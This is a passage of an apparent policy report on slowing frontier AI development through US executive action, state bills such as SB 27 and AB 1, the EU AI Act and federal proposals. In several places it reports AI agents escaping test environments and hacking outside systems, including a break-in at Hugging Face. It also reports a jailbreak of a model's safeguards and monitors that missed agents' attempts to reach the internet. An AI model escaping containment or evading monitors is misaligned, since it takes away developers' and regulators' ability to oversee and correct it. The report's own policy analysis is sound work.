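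Refusing cover would be far more powerful. If a developer could not legally train a frontier model without insurance, the mutual could block training until the developer met its conditions. Even then, the mutual would have a financial reason to prevent only the losses it might have to pay. It would have no such reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit, or a disaster that left nobody to make a claim.

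## Control by the US executive branch

A private agreement to slow frontier AI development could break antitrust law, and Congress takes a long time to pass new legislation. The president can act sooner, and between June and September 2026 the Trump administration intervened in frontier AI four times without a new statute.

| Date | What happened | Legal basis | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
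| June 2 | Order on early government access to new models | The president's authority over federal agencies | The order, but not the framework that followed |
| June 12 | Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law | Anthropic's account, then a letter that Reuters obtained |
| June 26 | OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 | None (a request) | OpenAI's announcement |
| September 29 | Accord with six companies | None (a promise) | The text |

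### The June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), was a response to the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. It has the National Security Agency (NSA) run a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

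The order covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that was brilliant at AI research but ordinary at hacking, although skill at AI research matters most for recursive self-improvement.

Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Trump had little choice, because an executive order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on private companies only where a statute already gives the president that power. Just Security argued that courts would have immediately blocked a permit system created without such a statute.

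The America First Policy Institute, which supports the order, points out that companies had already begun giving trusted defenders early access to their models. It says the order standardises that practice and lets the government learn sooner what new models can do. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, also likes the design but thinks it needs to be mandatory.

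### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days later the administration used a much stronger power. On the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using its two newest and most powerful models. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing in the nonprofit's lawsuit for the government's records. Anthropic cannot reliably sort its customers by nationality, so within hours it cut off all of them.

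The likely legal reasoning, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), is that export rules cover technology as well as goods, and that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement at once by sending a company an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new rule needs. It had already used such letters to block chip sales to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the Anthropic case the first known use of export controls of this kind. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* reports that the letter relied on a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

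Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds this plausible but doubts that the power reaches that far. Export law best fits a model's weights, but these stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, and it is far from clear that remote use is an export at all. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. The startup Legion LegalTech sued over the order later in June, as Lawfare reported, but the government lifted the controls about a week afterwards.

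The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were the last resort. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter, also raised the concern that military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models. The public evidence does not show whose account of the jailbreak was right.

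Lutnick withdrew the requirement by letter on June 30, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

This was a strange way to control the pace of AI, because it cut off customers completely but did not forbid Anthropic's American researchers to use the models to build the next ones. Its one direct effect on research was to exclude foreign staff, who, Rozenshtein points out, might include the people needed to fix the fault.

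### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody may read

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly, but on June 26, at the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had consulted the White House offices for science and technology policy and for cybersecurity. Nobody published a legal order, and there may not have been one. OpenAI complied but objected to making such government control over access "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

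The administration finished its voluntary framework at the end of July and went over it on August 4 with selected companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. Outsiders know about the framework mostly from press reports that Protect Democracy collected. It covers only closed models, so a developer that lets anyone download its weights is exempt. During the 30-day review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs all access to it and restricts its own employees' use.

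That last condition could slow research as well as sales. If it stops employees from using the model to build the next one, it amounts to a 30-day waiting period. Lifland's projections for longer and shorter waits suggest that this would delay the full automation of AI research by between two weeks and two months if the wait applied to every improvement. But the order ties the review to release, and a company may have used a model internally for months by then, so the delay would be much shorter.

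In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to Protect Democracy's requests, a total of 60 pages that included the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the exemptions it claimed for the framework covers classified information, yet in August a White House official had defended keeping the framework private by saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials also told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its reviews of models while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

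### Whether this is a licensing system

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He asks which models it covers and who may see its terms. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) gives the fuller argument. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that officials now set the standard a model must meet, help decide who gets it early and in practice decide when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to their request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and Conner thinks every later developer will take that as a threat.

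Some on the right share this view with Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made the same prediction when Trump signed the order and described it as confirmed by the end of June.

The administration says the framework is voluntary and is meant to get the best and most secure technology into use quickly. It treats the action against Anthropic as a separate response to a specific danger.

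Conner is right about June. An "is informed" letter is literally a licence requirement, and for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give foreigners its best models. For GPT-5.6, the argument rests on a reasonable but unproven inference about what OpenAI feared would happen if it refused. Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework has worked as a licence since August, because a company that waited for permission would look the same as one that simply cooperated.

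### The accord of September 29

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence takes its name from the term that Trump wants federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

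1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

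The last layer addresses a real weakness by providing that internal safety warnings should also reach directors who do not run the company. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The first layer also applies during training, so it starts earlier than a review before release.

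The accord does not oblige the directors to stop anything. If an outside auditor finds that a company's monitors miss a third of its agents' attempts to reach the internet, the committee should see that the company fixes this. But the accord sets no deadline for the repair and no penalty for ignoring the problem, and it gives nobody the power to hold back the model in the meantime. It also sets no limit on compute or speed. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings.

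Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company that breaks it risks its reputation and the president's displeasure, but no legal penalty. He also compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves. Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A serious argument for this approach is that the companies know their own systems best, they can start at once, and a promise made in public beside the president is harder to abandon quietly than one in a company's own policy. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) quotes Amodei's remark at the meeting that "we can win safely", though Amodei also told reporters the accord was only "a start".

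Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that was more specific than anything in the accord, which is the best reason to doubt that moral pressure is enough. The accord's most useful provision may be its most forward-looking one, in which the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

### Fast, but hard to predict

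The executive branch's great advantage is that it can act quickly. The Commerce Department cut off public access to two of the world's most capable models in one evening. No legislature could respond as quickly if a model turned out to be dangerous after release.

The executive branch has much less power over research. Export law governs what foreigners may have, so it offers no obvious way to cap the compute that American staff at an American company use for experiments. Biden's 2023 order on AI invoked the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their largest training runs, so a president may be able to demand some information about research without a new statute. But limiting the research would probably require the companies' consent or an act of Congress.

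Acting fast also requires having expert staff in place beforehand. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the Trump administration had dismissed the risks and so had not prepared. PYMNTS quotes Khan calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Companies could not have predicted either of June's interventions from the text of the order. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* reports that case-by-case interventions without clear rules create major uncertainty for the industry. A developer that doesn't know what officials will object to can't fix it in advance, and may lose weeks of sales without any gain in safety.

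### The cost of secrecy

Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its test, companies could train their models to score just below the threshold, and hackers would learn which skills the government fears most. This is a reason to hide the test questions, but a weak reason to hide the rules. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified while publishing a simple measure of compute or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

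Secrecy also removes one of the main benefits of a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back more readily when it can see that its rivals are doing the same. A company that cannot read the rules or find out who has accepted them lacks that assurance. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that companies the White House had not briefed would stay out because they knew too little about the review. A Semafor columnist suggested instead that the government has said little because it does not yet have much of a method to disclose.

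### Political favour

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it sent the June letter. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge had paused an earlier government ban on its products. The judge wrote that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then celebrated the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. Officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking ability.

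None of this proves that the letter was retaliation. The government lifted the controls in under three weeks, and in the same month it also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute. Conner concedes that another administration might have done the same. The government treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before launch instead of issuing an order afterwards, but that may be because officials had learned from the first case.

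The same power would be dangerously easy to use for other ends. A developer with billions of dollars of revenue waiting on a release will agree to a great deal to get it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could use this leverage to extract concessions from the labs and restrict speech. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and refusing the Democrats, or delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. With unpublished criteria, a company would struggle to prove any of this in court. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic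 to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

### What a new president could undo

Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI shortly after taking office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists it as defunct. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would also rescind Biden's export rule on AI, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation" (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The next president could cancel the June order just as easily in January 2029.

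A president's ability to remove a limit with one signature matters more for a limit on speed, which may have to last for years, than for an emergency measure. A developer that expected the limit to end with the president's term could stockpile chips and untested ideas until then, and a foreign government would have little reason to match a restraint that could be removed so easily.

Even programmes that the president creates can depend on Congress. The June order set up a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where AI companies and the government share information about software flaws. A 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing this information, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in 2025. A senior official said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

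Executive power is best suited to stopping a dangerous release for days or weeks until more durable controls take effect. The European Union and California already have laws on frontier models that do not depend on one official's goodwill.

### Signs that it is working, or that somebody is abusing it

Models with similar scores on the NSA's test should face similar restrictions, whoever made them, and this is the most telling thing to check. A congressional committee with security clearance could check it by comparing the scores with the decisions, without publishing either. Reviews should also finish within 30 days and lead to specific repairs that the developer can describe afterwards.

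Signs of abuse would include restrictions that follow a lawsuit or public criticism, early access for the president's political allies, and conditions unrelated to safety, such as limits on what a model may tell its users about the government. A developer given such conditions might keep quiet to protect its launch, so Congress would need to ask developers directly and protect those that answer.

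The accord is easier to judge because outsiders know what the companies promised. Each signatory could name its outside auditor, state what the auditor may examine, and report how many of the problems found remained unfixed after 90 days. The best evidence that the accord works would be a company postponing a profitable release because its auditor objected. If every auditor is satisfied but the companies keep disclosing new break-ins by their own agents, the four layers are not working.

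## Writing the limits into law

A statute can outlast the president who signs it, and it can restrict research that export controls barely touch. Its drafters must decide which companies it covers, what they must do, who settles doubtful cases, what happens to companies that disobey, and when the duties begin. Europe, California, New York and Congress have made these choices very differently, and few of the resulting laws and bills are meant to slow AI research.

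| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Internal deployment | Power to slow development |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Disputed | Can keep a model off the European market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Companies report the risks | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed | Disclosure only | None |
| California's SB 27 | Introduced on December 7 | Waiting period before research use | Compute cap, waiting period, further orders |
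| Amodei's five principles | An outline for a federal law | Risk assessment and waiting period | Safety gate and speed limit |
| Great American AI Act | A draft that nobody has introduced | Might block state rules on it | Would suspend state limits for three years |

### Which companies to cover

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, so legislators have mostly set thresholds in computing operations or dollars. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The RAISE Act, as New York's senators passed it in 2025, covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train advanced models, according to *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State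 Senate*, from State Senator Andrew Gounardes's office.

SB 27 combines both kinds of test. As Lifland and colleagues explain, its limits would apply to a developer that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, counting both compute and staff pay. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five labs. Anthropic would easily qualify, since it spent about $6 billion in the first half of 2026 on compute not used to serve customers.

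A training run of 10^25 operations is small for a company of this size. A developer with 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second (a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100), would reach that total in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. It could train a new model just below the limit twice a week, and each would be exempt from SB 27's cap and waiting period.

Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption the bill's main fault, because better algorithms keep making small models more useful for research. The spending test has a similar weakness, since it counts only research on models above the limit. To get under $1 billion a year, Anthropic would have to move more than nine-tenths of its research to smaller models, but a developer that spends $1.3 billion would have to move only a quarter.

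The compute limit does little to protect small companies, the usual reason for such an exemption, because the $1 billion test already excludes them. The bill could count everything a developer spends on AI research and apply the cap and the waiting period to all of its models, whatever their size, and startups would still be exempt from both.

### Laws that require disclosure

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must report a critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model, to the governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to a California State Senate press release, the law also protects employees who reveal critical risks and lets companies redact what they publish to protect intellectual property.

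The law covers what companies do with their models internally. A California State Assembly committee analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition includes risks from developing, storing or using a model as well as from releasing it. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks they see in their internal use of frontier models.

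A developer can report that its internal models are becoming more dangerous and still go on improving them. The law penalises a company for breaking its published framework, but lets the company decide what the framework says. The penalty gives a cautious company some protection against managers who would break the framework, but it also gives every company's lawyers a reason to remove any promise that might become expensive. A legislature that wants to enforce voluntary promises therefore has to set a minimum for what they contain.

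New York's RAISE Act has much the same effect. The version the legislature passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* classes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as transparency legislation. He supported them because in 2025 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, and a stricter law might have required useless paperwork while missing the real risks.

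The legislators behind all three laws no longer think disclosure is enough. In September 2026, Senator Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading companies to agree to pace development until safety research catches up, with independent verification, according to a press release from Wiener's office. They had to ask because none of their laws allowed a state to order companies to do this.

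### Europe and models that are not for sale

The EU AI Act requires more than disclosure. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks the models could pose across the EU. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

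Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, order its provider to reduce the risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Losing access to Europe could cost a developer a great deal, so the Commission may be able to bargain for changes that go well beyond how the model is sold there. But even if the model were withdrawn from Europe, the developer could keep it in California and use it to build the next one.

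The Commission also has a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the nearest thing to a safety gate in European law, but each company decides what is acceptable and whether it has met that standard.

The Commission may soon put the Act's reach over internal work to its first real test. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they contained and tested their models, and that some lawyers thought the Act's research exemption covered such testing.

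The lawyers have a strong textual argument. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before a company puts it on the market or into service, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of research models. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it is a poor fit for agents that left the laboratory against their developer's wishes.

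The Commission can reply that the Act requires providers to address risks from developing a model, a requirement that would make little sense if development were always exempt. The Act's preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. This reply is most persuasive for models that the company later sells in Europe. It is much weaker for research models that never leave the company, which are the ones that matter most for recursive self-improvement. A new law could avoid the dispute by attaching the duties to training and internal use, without mentioning a market.

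### What SB 27 would limit

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write these limits into law. From April 1, 2027, a covered developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait a set time after the last change to a frontier model before using the model to automate that research.

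Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill without either number. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64 percent for capabilities research today, so a 60 percent cap would change little, while a 15 percent cap would force a large cut. Lifland and colleagues worry that the legislature will choose figures that are too lenient. They think the bill might gain about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

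Developers would also publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on how they divide their compute, what their models can do, and how much faster employees think AI makes their work. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety, and the reports would help it decide when to do so. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as allowing even an absolute limit on how capable models may become.

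Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the office would have to make certain findings before it intervened, which could involve working with companies on alternatives. This requirement protects developers against arbitrary orders, but each finding also gives them something to challenge in court. Numbers written into the statute are harder to dispute but also harder to correct. SB 27 relies on both findings and numbers, which seems right for a law that regulators would be applying for the first time.

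The Office of Emergency Services may not have the staff for this work. It normally coordinates the response to earthquakes, floods and fires. Focal News reports that the office would change a cap every quarter. To do that, it would need people who can tell whether a jump in capability came from hidden compute or from a better algorithm.

### The two companion bills

A second bill introduced on the same day, AB 1, could supply some of that expertise. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's ASSURE Act, would have the state assign evaluators to large developers, who could no longer choose their own. Developers would have to assess severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The emergency office could order a company to suspend a model's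 training, use or release.

AB 1 sets safety conditions that must be met before development proceeds and allows an emergency halt, while SB 27 limits the speed of development whether or not anyone has found a problem. The two would work better together because evaluators inside the companies could check the compute reports that SB 27 requires. AB 1 would also rewrite SB 53 and lower its model threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

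Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 11 goes further than both and would temporarily pause the development of self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the bill's package would also require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe AI. A pause would need to define recursive self-improvement very carefully, since the term covers routine AI help with development as well as fully automated development.

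### How large a fine has to be

SB 27 would let California's attorney general seek court orders and fines. The fine for each violation could reach $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, for each day. The bill leaves that percentage blank too.

The size of the fine for breaking the cap is probably as important as the cap itself. Anthropic spent about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would add about 2 percent to that spending. A company that thought it could win the market by breaking the cap would willingly pay it. But if the daily fine were 0.1 percent of annual revenue, a developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe $50 million a day. After 30 days it would owe $1.5 billion, the same as the maximum fine under the European formula of 3 percent of revenue.

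Lifland and colleagues worry that the bill's civil penalties might be too weak and note that it has no criminal ones. A court order may be more effective than the fine, because executives who defy a judge risk being held in contempt. But a judge can't order the company to stop until somebody discovers the violation, and the bill is weakest at making sure violations are discovered.

### Auditors who arrive 18 months late

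Independent verification of the compute reports would begin only on October 1, 2028, a year and a half after the cap. Until then, according to Lifland and colleagues, the regulator itself would have no power to audit. Companies would report their own compliance with a limit that gives them a strong reason to cheat.

The delay covers the period that matters most to these critics. Daniel Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by May 2027, and the other members of the group put their even-odds dates later in 2027. If they are right, auditors would probably start work after AI reaches that capability, which the cap is meant to delay.

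Growth in compute makes the delay worse. If a developer's compute grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, it more than triples in 18 months. Under a 15 percent cap, the example company's research allowance would rise from 15 units to 49 before the first independent check, not far short of the 64 units it used before the cap.

Some delay before audits begin is understandable, because nobody has yet audited a frontier developer's compute, and a bad audit could wrongly find that a company had complied. In the meantime, the state could use cruder measures. It could require companies to keep complete logs from the first day, so that later auditors can check the early months, and let the attorney general inspect the logs immediately if an employee reports cheating.

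Even the April start is ambitious. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, after all of the group's even-odds dates. To meet the April date, both houses would have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, by two-thirds votes, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign it. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, the session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves about 12 weeks. The legislature also normally waits 30 days before acting on a new bill.

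Lifland and colleagues want the bill to pass and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so they have no reason to exaggerate its faults. Most of the faults they list can be fixed before the vote.

### The case against SB 27

Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who writes as Roon thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27, partly because it sets its cap as a fraction of a company's compute. Under such a cap, a company's allowance grows with every chip it buys. A limit in chip-hours would avoid this, but the state would have to decide how much research each company may do.

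Another common complaint is regulatory capture, the idea that big companies welcome rules that keep small ones out. Mowshowitz expects this complaint but thinks it is wrong, because the restrictions apply only to frontier labs. His argument is convincing for SB 27, since a startup below the $1 billion threshold could use any model for research while Anthropic had to wait. The bill is therefore more likely to help small developers than to hurt them.

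The risk of a badly implemented law deserves more weight. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it poorly or too aggressively. He supports it now only because fully automated AI research may be less than a year away. Someone who expects that to take five years could accept the rest of the argument and still prefer to start with AB 1, learn from the evaluators' reports, and write the limits into law afterwards.

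California's authority to act alone is also uncertain. The cap would apply to all of a developer's research, including work in other states, and companies could argue that one state may not regulate the whole country's commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even from farms in other states. But that law concerned goods sold in California. A limit on experiments at a data centre in Texas would reach further than that law did, and a developer might move research out of California to strengthen its case.

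The Trump administration has been looking for state AI laws to challenge in court. *Becker helps lead the way for AI controls*, from State Senator Josh Becker's office, mentions the president's executive order of December 2025, which tried to limit state regulation of AI. The order set up a group in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The order could not cancel those laws itself, because only Congress or a court can do that.

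### What Amodei wants from Congress

A federal law would avoid the doubt about state power. In June 2026 Amodei proposed one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Outside testers would examine models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei thought at the time that stricter measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" but that it was too early to ask for them.

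By November he was asking for some of them. Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

1. Risk assessments, including before a company trains a frontier model or deploys it internally.
2. Testing and auditing by the government or by organisations it licenses.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in the form of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.
5. Pacing the frontier, so that gains in capability come with corresponding gains in safety and security.

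The June proposal would not have regulated internal deployment. The November proposal would require an assessment before a company uses a model internally and a waiting period before the model helps with research. Because it has no compute cap, it would slow research less than SB 27 at first, but it could stop a particular model that SB 27's cap and waiting period would allow.

### Bills before Congress

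Nothing like this has become law. By September 2026, members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). According to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026), published later that month, the only one with a plausible chance of passing before the November elections was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by the time a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027.

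The proposal closest to a safety gate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would require developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment and penalize those that refuse, according to MacKenzie in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The tests would cover loss of control and help with weapons. This requirement could delay a product, but it would not by itself stop a company from using an untested model in its own research.

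The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to a July announcement from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power would give the government a clear legal basis for the kind of order it improvised against Anthropic in June. The bill would not slow development in ordinary times, and a shutdown order helps only if officials learn of the emergency while the company can still carry it out.

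Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, would rely on competition to raise safety standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk and raise the standard as companies improved. Models that met the standard for a risk would be shielded from state liability for it. Liccardo argues that this suits a fast-moving technology better than a fixed standard, and what happened to the 10^25 threshold supports him. But if no company can reliably control its most capable agents, even the industry's best practices would be inadequate, and companies that followed them would still gain legal protection.

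### Whether federal law should override the states

The federal proposal that matters most to SB 27 is the Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that has not been formally introduced. For three years, it would preempt, or override, state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) notes that it would also extend the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035. When the draft came out in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

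The case for preemption is stronger for pacing than for most AI rules. A company can adapt a chatbot to each state's law on deepfakes, but it has only one research programme, so the strictest state would set the pace for the whole country, and people in the other 49 states would have no vote on it. If California capped research compute at 15 percent and New York at 10, a company subject to both laws would have to stay under 10 percent.

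Yet if Congress passed the draft in mid-2027, the three-year preemption would stop states from limiting AI development until mid-2030, well after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to automate AI research. By preempting state limits without setting a federal one, Congress would in effect be deciding not to slow down.

Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz would let federal law preempt state laws on matters such as deepfakes and child safety. For frontier AI, he would accept preemption only of what the federal law itself regulates, at most. Under that rule, a federal waiting period might replace California's, but California's compute cap would stay in force until Congress passed its own. Companies would have a single national rule wherever Congress had written one.

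### What lawsuits can add

Some legislators would instead let people sue when an AI system harms them. A bill from Hawley and Democratic Senator Dick Durbin would do this by classifying AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Hawley's office). SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill's sponsors gave up liability provisions before it passed.

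One advantage of liability is that no regulator has to predict what will go wrong. But product law is better suited to a chatbot that hurts a customer than to an agent that escapes from a laboratory, since nobody bought the agent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing what existing law can do in such a case. In November his office sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, claiming that the company had failed to secure and monitor its models adequately during testing and to disclose the episode promptly.

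A judgment against OpenAI would give every developer a reason to contain its tests better. It would do little to slow the race, because a company that takes reasonable care can still move as fast as it likes, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and argues that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, but Liccardo's bill would offer that protection. This matters most when the legal standard is out of date, as the 10^25 threshold already is, because a company that could still be sued would have a reason to do more than the law required.

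## Slowing down when other countries are also racing

A federal law could slow every American developer at once, but it would not bind developers in China. Lawmakers would have to estimate how long the United States could go slower before losing its lead, and what it would take for China to slow down too.

### The fear of a Chinese lead

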